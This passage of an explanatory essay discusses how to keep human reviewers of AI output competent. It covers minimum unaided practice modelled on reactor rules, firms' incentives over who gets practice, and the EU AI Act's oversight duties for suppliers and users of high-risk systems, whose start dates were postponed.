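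Gan and Gan suggest borrowing three elements of the reactor rules for people who check AI output: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the catch rate reviewers must achieve. This seems better than copying the number of hours, because neither the pilot rule nor the reactor rule states how many faults someone who meets it will catch. A pharmacist could also spend 56 hours a quarter approving leaflets without reading any of them closely.

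Employers left to themselves may give practice to the wrong people. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that decides how much work to leave to an AI that outperforms its workers. If the workers can't leave, the firm gives the most practice to the least skilled, because they have the most to learn and bringing them up to a useful level costs least. If workers can move to a competitor, the firm may instead give the most practice to the most skilled, to attract and keep them. Neither motive ensures that the person who signs off a leaflet gets the practice. This paper too offers a model without measurements, but it lists steps that institutions already take, such as requiring a certain number of cases without AI before granting access to it.

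### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the companies that supply high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to interpret and override the output and remaining aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisations using the systems to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority.

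Neither article sets a catch rate or defines competence in terms of what a person remembers. The Act doesn't specify how overseers should stay competent or, as Gan and Gan point out, how an organisation should verify that they could manage if an automated component became unavailable. The wording also gives little indication of how much an organisation has to do. A hospital could comply by training its overseers once, recording their attendance and never testing whether they can still find an error. It could also comply by testing them with planted errors and having them practise regularly without aid.

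These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An AI system that only drafts leaflets for a pharmacist to approve might not count as high-risk, and then neither article would cover the pharmacist who has to notice the "5 g".
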